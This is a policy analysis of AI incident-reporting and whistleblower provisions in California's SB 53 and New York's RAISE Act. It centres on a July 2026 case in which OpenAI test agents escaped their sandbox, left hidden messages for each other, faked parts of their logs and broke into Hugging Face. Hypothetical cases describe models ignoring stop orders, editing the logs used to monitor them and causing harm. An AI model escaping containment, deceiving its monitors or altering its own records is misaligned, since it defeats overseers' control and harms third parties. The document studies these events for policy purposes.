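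The exclusion for evaluations exists because companies deliberately test whether their models will deceive them, and they would have a reason to test less if they had to report every positive result. The wording is fairly narrow. "This behavior" means deceiving the developer to subvert its controls, so deception that turns up unexpectedly in a test of something else can still be reportable. A company could try to widen the exclusion by describing its tests as designed to elicit all kinds of misbehaviour. The exclusion's scope matters for the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, which began while OpenAI was evaluating its agents' cybersecurity skills, according to *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026). The exclusion does not apply to the other categories, so a developer would still have to report an injury caused by a model that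 escaped its control during a test.

The duty covers incidents "pertaining to" the developer's models, which can include incidents at a customer's site. In a letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, three trade groups asked for an exemption for models that unaffiliated companies had substantially modified. The final law has no such exemption, and it is unclear when a heavily modified model stops being the original developer's.

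### When the clock starts

California requires companies to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of "discovering" it, but the statute does not define discovery. If engineers notice strange behaviour and the company's lawyers decide three weeks later that it was a critical safety incident, the company could argue that it discovered the incident only then.

This argument is harder to make in New York. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) starts the 72 hours when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to establish a "reasonable belief" that one has. The second test depends on the facts the developer has, so it should not be able to extend the deadline by delaying a formal decision.

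Governor Hochul had proposed California's 15-day deadline, with a report due only once an incident had definitely taken place, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The legislature's bill had required a report within 72 hours of a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, and legislative leaders restored both terms in negotiations. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quoted a weaker version, still in circulation that December, in which the 72 hours began only when the company determined that an incident had occurred.

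Under both laws, a developer that finds an incident has put someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. According to the California committee's analysis, the developer must still send the ordinary report to OES afterwards.

The 24-hour rule applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. If thieves copied a model's weights and were about to use them in an attack, neither law would require the company to warn anyone until the theft had led to an injury. The rule is most useful when an incident has already hurt someone and may hurt more people, or when a deceptive model is about to do something dangerous.

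Both laws let a developer file an amended report when it learns more. This addresses the trade groups' complaint that a company may not know all the facts within 15 days, and they would presumably object even more to 72 hours. Reporting early is not an admission of fault. The New York State Senate's *A. 9449*, the Assembly's version of the rewrite, preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

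### What the report contains and who receives it

The reporting forms in both states have to cover four things:

- the date of the incident;
- why it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a "short and plain statement" describing it;
- whether it was associated with internal use of a model.

A report of a few sentences could satisfy either statute. Neither expressly requires the company to say how many people the incident affected, whether the danger is continuing or what it has done in response. In New York, the office within the Department of Financial Services could require these details by regulation. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the department already has experience receiving cyber incident reports.

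In California, the report goes to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The agency's page about the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a portal where developers can file confidentially. The public can also use the portal, and New York must set up a similar system. A hospital or business harmed by a model could therefore file its own report if it knew a frontier model was involved. Officials in both states must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

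A federal reporting system could eventually replace the separate state reports. Either agency may designate a federal standard at least as strict as its own, and a developer could then comply by following it. New York would still require the developer to send it a copy of each report at the same time as the federal government. California's provision, in Counsel Stack's copy of the statute, has no equivalent requirement, so OES might have to rely on federal officials to pass the reports on.

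### Three invented events

In these examples both laws are in force, and a large developer operates its models in both states.

In a hypothetical case, a frontier model running an automated chemistry laboratory ignores an instruction to stop on 1 March 2027 and releases a toxic gas that injures two technicians. At 10 a.m. on 2 March, the developer finds logs showing that the model overrode the instruction, and learns that the model still controls similar equipment at a second site. The developer has to report the incident because it is a loss of control that caused bodily injury. The danger at the second site also triggers the 24-hour rule.

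At 9 a.m. on 5 April, an engineer finds that a model used for AI research has been editing the logs that the company uses to monitor it, making unapproved experiments look approved. The event was not part of a test, and nobody was hurt. The model deceived its developer and subverted its monitoring, but the company might argue that a few unauthorised experiments did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. A critic would reply that a model able to hide experiments could hide something much worse. The company's internal review ends at 9 a.m. on 26 April and concludes that the event qualifies as a critical safety incident.

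**Misdirected payments.** A developer learns that its model, which handles payments for a bank, has ignored instructions to stop and sent $40 million to the wrong accounts. The model accurately recorded everything it did. Nobody was hurt, the loss is far below $1 billion, and the model did not deceive its developer. On the natural reading of both laws, the developer does not have to report this.

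| Event | 24-hour alert | New York deadline | California deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury in a laboratory | 10 a.m., 3 March | 10 a.m., 5 March | 17 March |
| Altered logs, if the engineer's discovery starts the clock | None | 9 a.m., 8 April | 20 April |
| Altered logs, if the review's conclusion starts the clock | None | 9 a.m., 29 April | 11 May |
| Misdirected payments | None | None | None |

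In the case of the altered logs, the engineer's findings probably started the 72 hours on 5 April under New York's reasonable-belief test, so the company would have been wrong to wait for its review. But if the review had concluded that the catastrophic risk had not materially increased, the company would have filed nothing in either state. An official could have disputed that conclusion only after learning about the event some other way.

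### Who sees the reports

Incident reports are exempt from both states' public records laws. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires the developer to tell the public, the people affected or other AI companies about an incident, even if those companies' models might have the same flaw. The developer may still publish its own account.

When California's OES and attorney general decide whether to share a report with other state or federal officials, they must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. New York's office may weigh the same risks but doesn't have to, and it can send reports to "other governmental entities" without further limit. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* claims this wider access as one of the advantages over California's law.

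New York's wording, unlike California's, seems broad enough to include other states. Narayan proposes that New York share confidential AI safety reports with states across the country through an existing platform for financial regulators. This would need no new legislation and would help states that have no reporting law, though their officials would also have to keep the reports confidential.

The public will have to rely mainly on annual summaries. OES must produce them from 1 January 2027, and New York's office must start a year later. Both must anonymise and combine the incident information. Each summary goes to the state's governor and legislators, and the California committee expected OES to publish its version.

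Anonymity will be hard to achieve because there are few frontier developers. If OES received only one report in a year, the summary would have to be vague to avoid identifying the company. The summaries will also come too late to serve as a warning, since an incident in February might not appear in one until the following January.

### How the definition narrowed

Earlier versions of both bills would have covered many more events. In New York's June 2025 version, the term "safety incident" covered known cases of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. According to Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, it also covered several kinds of event that had caused no harm, if they gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of critical harm. These included a model acting autonomously without a user's request, the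 theft or escape of model weights, and a critical failure of the developer's controls.

California's July 2025 bill would have required developers to report the theft of model weights even if no one was injured, and a loss of control that caused property damage. They would also have had to report a model that deceived its developer to subvert the developer's controls, whether or not this increased the risk of a catastrophe. That month Senator Wiener also agreed to amendments, set out by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, that would have required developers to report when a model first reached one of their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

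| Event | New York, June 2025 | California, July 2025, with the agreed amendments | Both laws now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it shows increased risk | Reportable | Only if it leads to death or injury |
| Loss of control | Probably reportable if it shows increased risk | Reportable if it causes death, injury or property damage | Only if it causes death or injury, or harm on a catastrophic scale |
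| Deceiving the developer to subvert controls | Probably reportable if it shows increased risk | Reportable outside tests for it | Only outside tests for it, and if it shows materially increased risk |
| First reaching a dangerous-capability threshold | Not listed | Reportable | Not reportable |

The dropped category for dangerous capabilities comes closest to what Ball and Kokotajlo asked for in 2024, although the report would have gone confidentially to the attorney general rather than to the public. In the earlier example, testers find on 1 February that a model can break into corporate networks. If the company's thresholds covered that ability, the dropped category would have required it to tell the attorney general by 16 February. Under the final law, OES would hear on 31 March at the earliest, through a summary that need not describe the capability.

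Neither law makes the emergence of a capability a reportable incident, even though California's legislature found that timely incident reports would help the government respond if dangerous "advanced capabilities emerge" in frontier models. New York's findings contain a similar passage.

California's July amendments widened the definition of catastrophic risk in one respect, by lowering the casualty threshold from more than 100 to more than 50, and New York later adopted the lower figure. This makes little difference to incident reporting, because the news would cover an event that killed 60 people even without a report.

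In September 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed a change limiting some incident categories to events that "actually result in harm" among the concessions to the bill's opponents. The committee did not explain why the opponents' concerns justified this change. Route Fifty reported that New York's rewrite was meant largely to match California's language, so New York adopted its narrow categories too.

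A narrow definition has better arguments in its favor than the ones on record. Whether someone was injured is usually easier to establish than whether an event increased the risk of a catastrophe. Without the condition about catastrophic risk, a developer might have had to report a model that hid a trivial shortcut from an automated monitor. Hundreds of such reports could make the serious ones hard to find, particularly at an agency with few AI specialists. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, and a state could ask them to report minor events together every few months. The definition did not have to exclude a stolen model or a $40 million loss to keep the number of reports manageable.

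### Whether the deadline or the definition matters more

New York would receive a report on the laboratory injury 12 days before California would, because its deadline is shorter. METR found that the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months. If AI capabilities grow at the same rate, they increase by about 8% in 12 days. The police and the technicians' employer would probably have known about the injury already.

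The definition of a critical safety incident determines whether the states hear about the other two events at all. California's July 2025 bill, which had a 15-day deadline, would have required reports on the altered logs by 20 April and on the misdirected payments by 22 June. New York's present law does not require a report on the payments and may never require one on the logs. A broad definition with a 15-day deadline would therefore be more useful for early warning than a narrow one with a 72-hour deadline.

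New York's June 2025 bill defined safety incidents broadly and set a short deadline for reporting them, but because it required "demonstrable evidence", companies would have had to make much the same judgement as they do now. As Gluck observed, such qualifiers raise the threshold for reporting. California's July bill was clearer because it had no such test for deception or stolen weights.

Fast reporting matters most while an incident is still going on. If a model were spreading through other companies' networks, a report 12 days sooner could decide whether those companies stopped it in time. But even if the model did a great deal of damage to computers, New York's 72-hour deadline would apply only if the model also injured someone, deceived its developer, or caused more than $1 billion in losses.

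## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion as a test of the reporting rules

In July 2026, OpenAI's models left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The intrusion was the first major test of SB 53's incident rules, and California officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report it. The law's wording reasonably supports that conclusion, but not the explanation in some press coverage that the law exempts events during a safety test.

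### What happened

OpenAI was testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks and had reduced their safeguards to see the full extent of their abilities. The models were supposed to stay in isolated environments with no internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that agents, which are copies of a model working on separate tasks, found ways to get online and leave messages for one another. Some inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke in to look for them. An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of this, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which was available to customers, also took part.

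About 1,200 agents found the shared message board and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a California State Assembly briefing paper for legislators, cites a count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no evidence of tampering with the public models it hosts.

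| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a note for other agents, which it should not have been able to do |
| 26 May | An agent gets unauthorised internet access; late in the month, an OpenAI team notices activity of both kinds |
| 4–8 July | Agents overload an internal OpenAI service; OpenAI rebuilds it, and agents get back online |
| 10–12 July | Agents find Hugging Face credentials, break into its servers and spread through them |
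| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an autonomous AI system has broken into its infrastructure |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces publicly that its models were responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full technical report |

Some authorities knew about the intrusion early on. Hugging Face reported it to law enforcement, and an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. The legal question is whether SB 53 also obliged OpenAI to report to OES.

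### The categories that require harm

Peter Wallich, a former employee of the UK's AI Security Institute, called most existing AI regulation "fundamentally limited" because it does not cover models that companies use internally. Kahn and Forlini (2026) quoted him in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* the day after OpenAI's announcement. His criticism applies to SB 53's transparency reports, but the incident rules cover all frontier models, including unreleased ones.

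The intrusion still falls outside three of the four categories. The categories for model weights and loss of control both require a death or an injury, and neither has been reported. The agents had plainly escaped OpenAI's control in the ordinary sense, but the loss-of-control category does not cover that unless someone was hurt.

The category for catastrophic harm comes closer to applying. OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control, both of which are listed in AGORA's copy of the statute. But the harm also has to reach the legal threshold for casualties or property damage, and nothing published about the intrusion suggests losses near that level.

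### Whether the agents' deception was reportable

The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. It doesn't require harm, but the deception must happen outside a test designed to elicit it and must show materially increased catastrophic risk.

The Assembly's briefing paper omits this category. It summarises reportable incidents as those that result in death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage, so legislators who relied on it would not have known about the one category that might apply to the intrusion.

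Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, went through the reporting conditions within days of OpenAI's announcement. They were unsure whether the agents had deceived anyone, because the public accounts did not reveal whether the agents had tried to hide their actions or had simply used every means available to solve the task.

The evidence of deception has grown stronger since METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, published an independent investigation on 26 August. According to Mission Local, METR found that agents left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs. If they faked the logs to get past OpenAI's monitoring, that is the kind of deception the law describes. If they faked them only to make an automated grader accept their answers, OpenAI could argue that they were cheating on a test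 rather than subverting its controls.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says SB 53 did not apply because it "expressly excludes" the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. This is a misreading, because the exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill within an isolated environment, and by its own account the agents' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Arnold and Llerena also think the exclusion arguably does not apply.

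The timeline is another reason to reject KQED's reading. The first unauthorised message, on 12 May, came during a training run, as did other early attempts to communicate and get online. An exclusion for evaluations cannot cover what a model does in training, however broadly a company interprets it.

Arnold and Llerena consider the remaining condition, about catastrophic risk, the hardest to satisfy. They point out that almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases the possible damage to some extent, and an intrusion with limited financial harm and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties.

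OpenAI's own statements support the opposite view. In its July announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the intrusion "an unprecedented cyber incident" and said it implied that hacking abilities seen in tests "do apply in real-world settings". In August the company called it a "warning shot" for the world. After saying this publicly, OpenAI would find it awkward to tell a court that the event had not demonstrated a material increase in risk. But a company can believe its models have become more dangerous without believing that they are now materially more likely to cause a disaster on the scale the law describes.

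The deception category therefore might apply, and the case for it became stronger once investigators found the faked logs. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, gave the agency's view before that discovery, telling a joint hearing of two Assembly committees on 10 August that the event "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. That view is clearly right for the three categories that require harm. It is defensible for deception, but the question is disputed and no court has ruled on it.

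Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, is more cautious. On 7 December she introduced AB 1, a bill to strengthen SB 53. Her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) calls it "unclear" whether any of the past year's incidents, including this one, met the threshold. Her reading fits the statute best. It is also a serious criticism, since a reporting law is little use if legislators still cannot tell five months later whether it covered the year's most prominent incident.

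### What New York would have required

The RAISE Act would have left the same doubt if it had been in force, because its definition of a critical safety incident is identical to SB 53's. Arnold and Llerena note that Illinois's SB 315 also uses this definition.

Location might also have mattered under New York's law, which covers only models with some connection to the state. GPT-5.6 Sol would almost certainly have qualified because it was on sale there. OpenAI could have argued that the internal research model did not, unless employees in New York had worked on it or computers there had run it.

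If the event was reportable, New York would have required a report much sooner than California, but the starting date matters more than this difference. The table shows the deadlines for four possible starting dates.

| What starts the clock | New York, 72 hours | California, 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised internet access on 26 May, if OpenAI's team noticed it that day | 29 May | 10 June |
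| The security team opens an incident on 5 July | 8 July | 20 July |
| The security alert on 19 July | 22 July | 3 August |
| The link to Hugging Face on 20 July | 23 July | 4 August |

The last two rows are the most realistic. On either date, New York's office would have received its report a day or two after OpenAI's public announcement, and California's office about two weeks after it. Since neither law requires much detail, officials would probably have learned more from OpenAI's website.

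Only the rules in the first two rows could have led to a warning before the intrusion. New York's reasonable-belief test depends on what OpenAI knew at the time. In late May, OpenAI knew that agents were communicating and getting online without permission. It is hard to argue that this behavior alone demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and the people who dealt with the July outage did not know how significant the messages were. New York's office would most likely have heard nothing until late July either.

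### How officials and critics responded

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, had opened an investigation into OpenAI by early September. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarising a Politico report, quotes him as saying that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". He was also watching whether the wider industry complied with state laws on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights, a list that did not include SB 53.

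Bonta also has authority over OpenAI outside SB 53. He approved OpenAI's 2025 restructuring in return for a binding agreement that included security commitments. One required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigns over the restructuring, argues that these commitments cover the decisions that led to the intrusion, such as how to supervise an untested model and how soon to resume testing after a problem. If so, the state's strongest claim may come from an agreement that no other AI company has signed.

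Alabama did not need an AI reporting law to investigate either. Its Attorney General's Office announced a subpoena to find out whether OpenAI's safeguards had violated the state's consumer protection law. Voluntary requests have been less productive. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, asked OpenAI for its logs, and in a follow-up letter his office called the company's reply "insufficient" because OpenAI had not released them.

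Scott Wiener said his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the event because it offered several routes to a report, but he did not specify them in the remarks Mission Local published. Nathan Calvin of Encode claimed more modestly that SB 1047 would have let the state start setting up mandatory audits and requiring companies to prevent incidents like this one. Calvin's argument seems stronger because an audit can find a weak test environment before anything escapes from it, though nobody can know whether an annual audit would have found this one.

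The governor's office replied that Newsom had signed SB 53, which "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". This is only partly true. The Department of Technology's annual review covers which models and developers the law applies to, but not the definition of a critical safety incident, and OES cannot widen that definition by regulation. The legislature would have to pass another bill for the law to clearly cover events like this one. OpenAI itself has since called for SB 53 to be strengthened.

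OES defended the narrow definition in a statement to Mission Local, saying that the law was never meant to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. Excluding some incidents is reasonable, since an office that monitors catastrophic risk would have little use for a report that criminals had stolen an AI company's payroll data. But a company's own models breaking into another company without instructions is a much rarer and more relevant event, and a state could require reports of it without requiring them for every cybersecurity incident.

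The July 2025 version of SB 53, which had no catastrophic-risk condition for deception, would have come close to doing this. Under that version, OpenAI would have had a much harder time arguing that it had nothing to report.

### Other incidents and the report to Brussels

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations after a misconfigured test environment gave them internet access. Meta later disclosed unauthorised access to outside systems too. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover these incidents either. The deception category would be even harder to apply to Anthropic's cases, since a model can use an open connection without deceiving anyone.

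In September, OpenAI confirmed another case, which outside researchers had discovered. Its agents had taken over a disused German wiki in the spring and passed messages through it for two months, in about 18,000 posts. The European Commission says OpenAI has filed an incident report on this case (TNW, *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*). The Commission would not say when it received the report, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI met the EU AI Act's requirement to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems (Euractiv, *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

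The confirmed filing does not concern Hugging Face. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face intrusion was reportable under the EU's rules but that future incidents may not be. One difficulty is that the EU duties begin when a company puts a model on the market, and the model chiefly responsible for the intrusion was never for sale. GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement presumably strengthens the case for reporting. SB 53 does cover unreleased models, but it mostly requires a report only after someone is hurt, whereas the EU's rules can apply to less severe harm.

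### Whether a reporting duty would have given earlier warning

OpenAI had signs of trouble about six weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face, but it did not recognise what they meant, so it could not have reported the danger. Hugging Face announced the intrusion three days before OpenAI's own security alert. OpenAI has since said that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach if it had been running on these tests. Better monitoring would probably have helped more in this incident than a shorter legal deadline.

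A broader definition might still have helped indirectly. If unauthorised internet access by a model were reportable without an injury, the team that noticed it in May would have had a reason to tell the company's lawyers, who would have had to ask what else the agents were doing. The company could then have connected the internet access with the agents' other activity before July. But it might also have sent OES a three-sentence report of a minor technical fault, which OES might have filed without taking further action.

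The case is a poor guide to how readily companies disclose incidents. OpenAI made its announcement after Hugging Face had already published, when staying silent would have been risky too. Anthropic's review is more encouraging, because no victim had forced the company to act. But the public knows only about incidents that a company chose to disclose or an outsider found. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, from the European policy think tank cep, calls the goodwill of two companies "a weak foundation for a security regime". Other developers may have had similar incidents and said nothing. On OES's reading of SB 53, they would have broken no reporting rule as long as nobody was hurt.

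## Reporting a danger as an employee

A company that keeps quiet about a dangerous model may not be breaking any reporting rule, so outsiders often depend on an employee to tell them. SB 53 protects some employees who warn their managers or the authorities about a catastrophic risk. The RAISE Act does not protect employees, and New York relies on its general labour law. Neither state's rules protect someone who goes to the press, which is how the public learns of the danger in AI 2027.

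Suppose tests show that a company's newest internal model can shut down a regional power grid without human help, and the company is about to connect the model to the internet anyway. At the company, the researcher who ran the tests and an engineer who maintains the computers the model runs on both think this is reckless.

### Who counts as a covered employee

SB 53's main protections apply to a "covered employee", which AGORA's text defines as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The researcher almost certainly qualifies. The engineer probably doesn't, even with a copy of the same test results, because the definition depends on the employee's job.

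The employer has to be a frontier developer, but not necessarily a large one. The employee provisions cover all of its general-purpose models, including those below the computing threshold. They also use a slightly wider definition of a critical safety incident, which includes a theft of model weights if it damages property. Someone who guards the weights can therefore reasonably argue that they are covered.

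Contractors can't make that argument. The July 2025 version of the bill protected them, according to a California Assembly analysis from that month, but the September amendments removed that protection. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that outside auditors and red-teamers (people hired to attack a model's safeguards) would lose protection as a result. The San Francisco Public Press reported that December that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry. The definition doesn't mention former employees either.

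### What the employee may report, and to whom

A covered employee can report "a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" that results from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53's rules for developers. In both cases, the employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the information they report reveals the danger or violation.

The researcher seems to meet the test for a danger, because a regional blackout could cause more than $1 billion in damage and an attack by an unsupervised model is one of the listed kinds of conduct. The researcher's belief has to be reasonable, even if it turns out to be wrong, and the researcher doesn't have to wait for a blackout before reporting.

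SB 53 appears to protect employees who report a risk before anyone is hurt. The San Francisco Public Press reports that it protects them only after someone has been hurt, unless they accurately predict a catastrophe, but this appears to be a misreading. The law's list of critical safety incidents, most of which require harm, determines whose job qualifies for protection. A separate provision covers what those employees may report, and it refers to risk. When the newspaper asked Senator Wiener whether the law protected people who spoke up before any harm occurred, he answered that it would be "before or after", which fits the text.

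The threshold is still high. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) argued that an employee would struggle to show that a risk was foreseeable, material and large enough, and that companies would contest each of those terms in court. An employee who expected a model to kill five people would not meet the test. An employee who discovered that a model was secretly loyal to the chief executive, or that it had taken over the company's research, would also fall short without a link to mass casualties or very large damage. These are among the dangers that worry the AI 2027 authors most.

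Reporting a violation can be much easier. A large developer has to follow its own safety framework, so an employee who sees it break the framework can report that without predicting any deaths. If the company in the example had promised an outside review before connecting such a model to the internet and then skipped the review, the researcher could report the broken promise.

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees in every industry who report violations of the law to certain bodies, and SB 53 leaves those rights intact for people who are not covered employees. Before SB 53, section 1102.5 was little help to someone reporting that a company had broken its voluntary safety policy, because doing so was often legal. Under SB 53, breaking a published safety framework can itself be a violation. The narrow definition of a covered employee therefore matters most when a company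 is doing something dangerous that breaks no law. Such cases are more common when the company's framework is vague, since there is less in it to violate.

The employee may take the information to:

- the attorney general, including through an existing state hotline;
- a federal authority;
- a manager with authority over the employee;
- another covered employee who has the authority to investigate or fix the problem.

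Luskin found it unclear whether "the Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. SB 53 elsewhere requires the same attorney general to report to California's legislature, so the term means California's. Luskin also found it unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority, and the law doesn't settle that question.

Cal OES is missing from the list, although it handles incident reports. SB 53 would not clearly protect the researcher from being fired for warning Cal OES about a danger that broke no law. The list also leaves out journalists, state legislators and independent safety organisations.

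Reports to the attorney general are exempt from the public records law. From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must send the legislature and the governor an annual summary of anonymised and combined information from the reports.

### The anonymous channel inside the company

A large developer must also give covered employees a "reasonable" way to report a danger or a violation to the company anonymously. To use it, an employee needs only a good-faith belief, a lower standard than reasonable cause.

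The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must show the reports and its responses to its officers and directors. If a report accuses one of them of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to show it to that person.

If the researcher filed a report on 1 March, the first update would be due around the beginning of April, and the directors might not see the report until the end of May. A report doesn't oblige the company to stop, so it could have connected the model to the internet by then, but its directors could no longer easily claim that nobody had told them.

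It is also hard to stay anonymous in a small team. If four people have seen the test results, a manager can probably guess who wrote the report. The statute doesn't forbid the company from trying to find out, although punishing the employee would be illegal if the report also met the stricter test for protection.

### What happens after retaliation

A developer may not retaliate against a covered employee for making a protected report, or use a policy or contract to prevent such a report. A confidentiality agreement therefore can't stop a covered employee from making a protected report to the attorney general.

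If the company fires the researcher, the researcher can sue. The researcher first has to show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the dismissal. The company then has to prove, by "clear and convincing" evidence, that it would have fired the researcher anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. This is a considerably higher standard than the researcher's, and it favours employees when the company had mixed motives.

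A court can also issue a temporary order before the trial if there is reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred. It must consider whether the company's conduct would discourage other employees from speaking up. The order stays in force during an appeal, but it cannot prevent the company from disciplining the employee for something unrelated.

SB 53 is less clear about what an employee can recover. It provides for attorney's fees, but Luskin notes that it does not specify back pay, compensation or punitive damages, and sets no time limit for suing. It also allows companies to send disputes to private arbitration. Employees can combine SB 53 with other remedies, and Luskin thinks California's ordinary rules on wrongful dismissal may give AI employees better rights than SB 53.

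The state's civil penalties do not cover retaliation or failure to set up an anonymous channel, so enforcing these rules depends mainly on employees willing to sue a very rich company.

### The right-to-warn letter

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for much broader rights in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Eight of the thirteen were former employees, and the four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously.

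The letter followed a dispute over the agreements that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. William Saunders, who also signed the letter, later told a Senate hearing that employees who refused to sign the agreement would lose all their equity, and that it barred those who signed from criticising the company or revealing that the agreement existed. Kokotajlo refused to sign, and AIWI says his public account of this prompted the letter. TechRepublic reported that the letter came about two weeks after the agreements became public. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and OpenAI said it would release most former employees from the non-disparagement terms.

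The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were not enough, because those protections focus on illegal activity and many of the risks were not yet regulated. They asked companies to commit to four principles.

| The letter's principle | What SB 53 provides |
|---|---|
| No agreement forbids criticism of the company over risks, and nobody loses vested equity for such criticism | A ban on agreements and retaliation that block reports to the listed recipients |
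| Current and former employees have a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation | An anonymous channel to the company for covered employees of large developers, and a separate route to the attorney general |
| Current and former employees may raise concerns with the public, the board, regulators or a suitable independent organisation, if they protect trade secrets | Protection for reports to managers, certain colleagues, the attorney general and federal authorities |
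| The company does not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed | Nothing |

On the first principle, SB 53 would have voided any part of OpenAI's agreement that stopped a covered employee from writing to the attorney general, but not a ban on criticising OpenAI in public. The San Francisco Public Press adds that the law does not mention companies taking back equity. That could count as retaliation if the employee had made a protected report, but a former employee would first have to persuade a court that the law applied to them.

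SB 53 comes closest to the second principle, but its reporting channel leads only to the company, not to an independent organisation. The signatories wanted a process that employees could verify was anonymous, whereas the statute requires only a reasonable process.

The largest difference is over disclosure to the public. The signatories accepted that employees should start with an anonymous process once an adequate one existed, and should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. Saunders's *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* distinguishes trade secrets, which would help another organisation copy a system, from the much larger category of confidential information, which includes internal discussions and details of safety systems. The letter's third principle protects trade secrets but lets employees discuss risks openly.

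If SB 53 had been in force in 2024, it probably would not have protected Kokotajlo. His job was to forecast the future of AI, which may not count as assessing the risk of critical safety incidents, and he went public with his concerns after he left.

### Why California's protections became narrower

The governor's working group had recommended protecting contractors and third parties as well as all employees. It also suggested that legislators might protect good-faith reports of risks even when no law had been broken. SB 53 follows the second suggestion only for catastrophic risks and covered employees.

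Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, explained the change to the San Francisco Public Press. AI companies had warned Wiener's team that insiders might reveal proprietary information. Gandhi said that if too many people had the protections, the number who "might take advantage of this in an unfair way" would become very high. He wanted to protect the public while taking the companies' concern about trade secrets seriously.

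This argument supports limiting who may receive a report more than it supports limiting who may make one. A contractor's report to the attorney general would be as confidential as an employee's. But covering more people would probably lead to more lawsuits, some of them public and unfounded.

Three trade groups called the provisions an unnecessary rewrite of California's whistleblower law. In the letter quoted by the Assembly committee, they objected to special rules for one industry and said existing law drew a clear line by protecting reports of illegal conduct. They argued that a test based on danger would be subjective because researchers often disagree about what is risky. Their concern about clarity was reasonable, but under existing law alone, the researcher in the example would probably have been protected only if the company had also broken a law.

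Nobody has publicly said who proposed the new definition. Wiener's communications director told the San Francisco Public Press that the amendments came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Wiener said soon after the bill passed that he could not recall many of the details.

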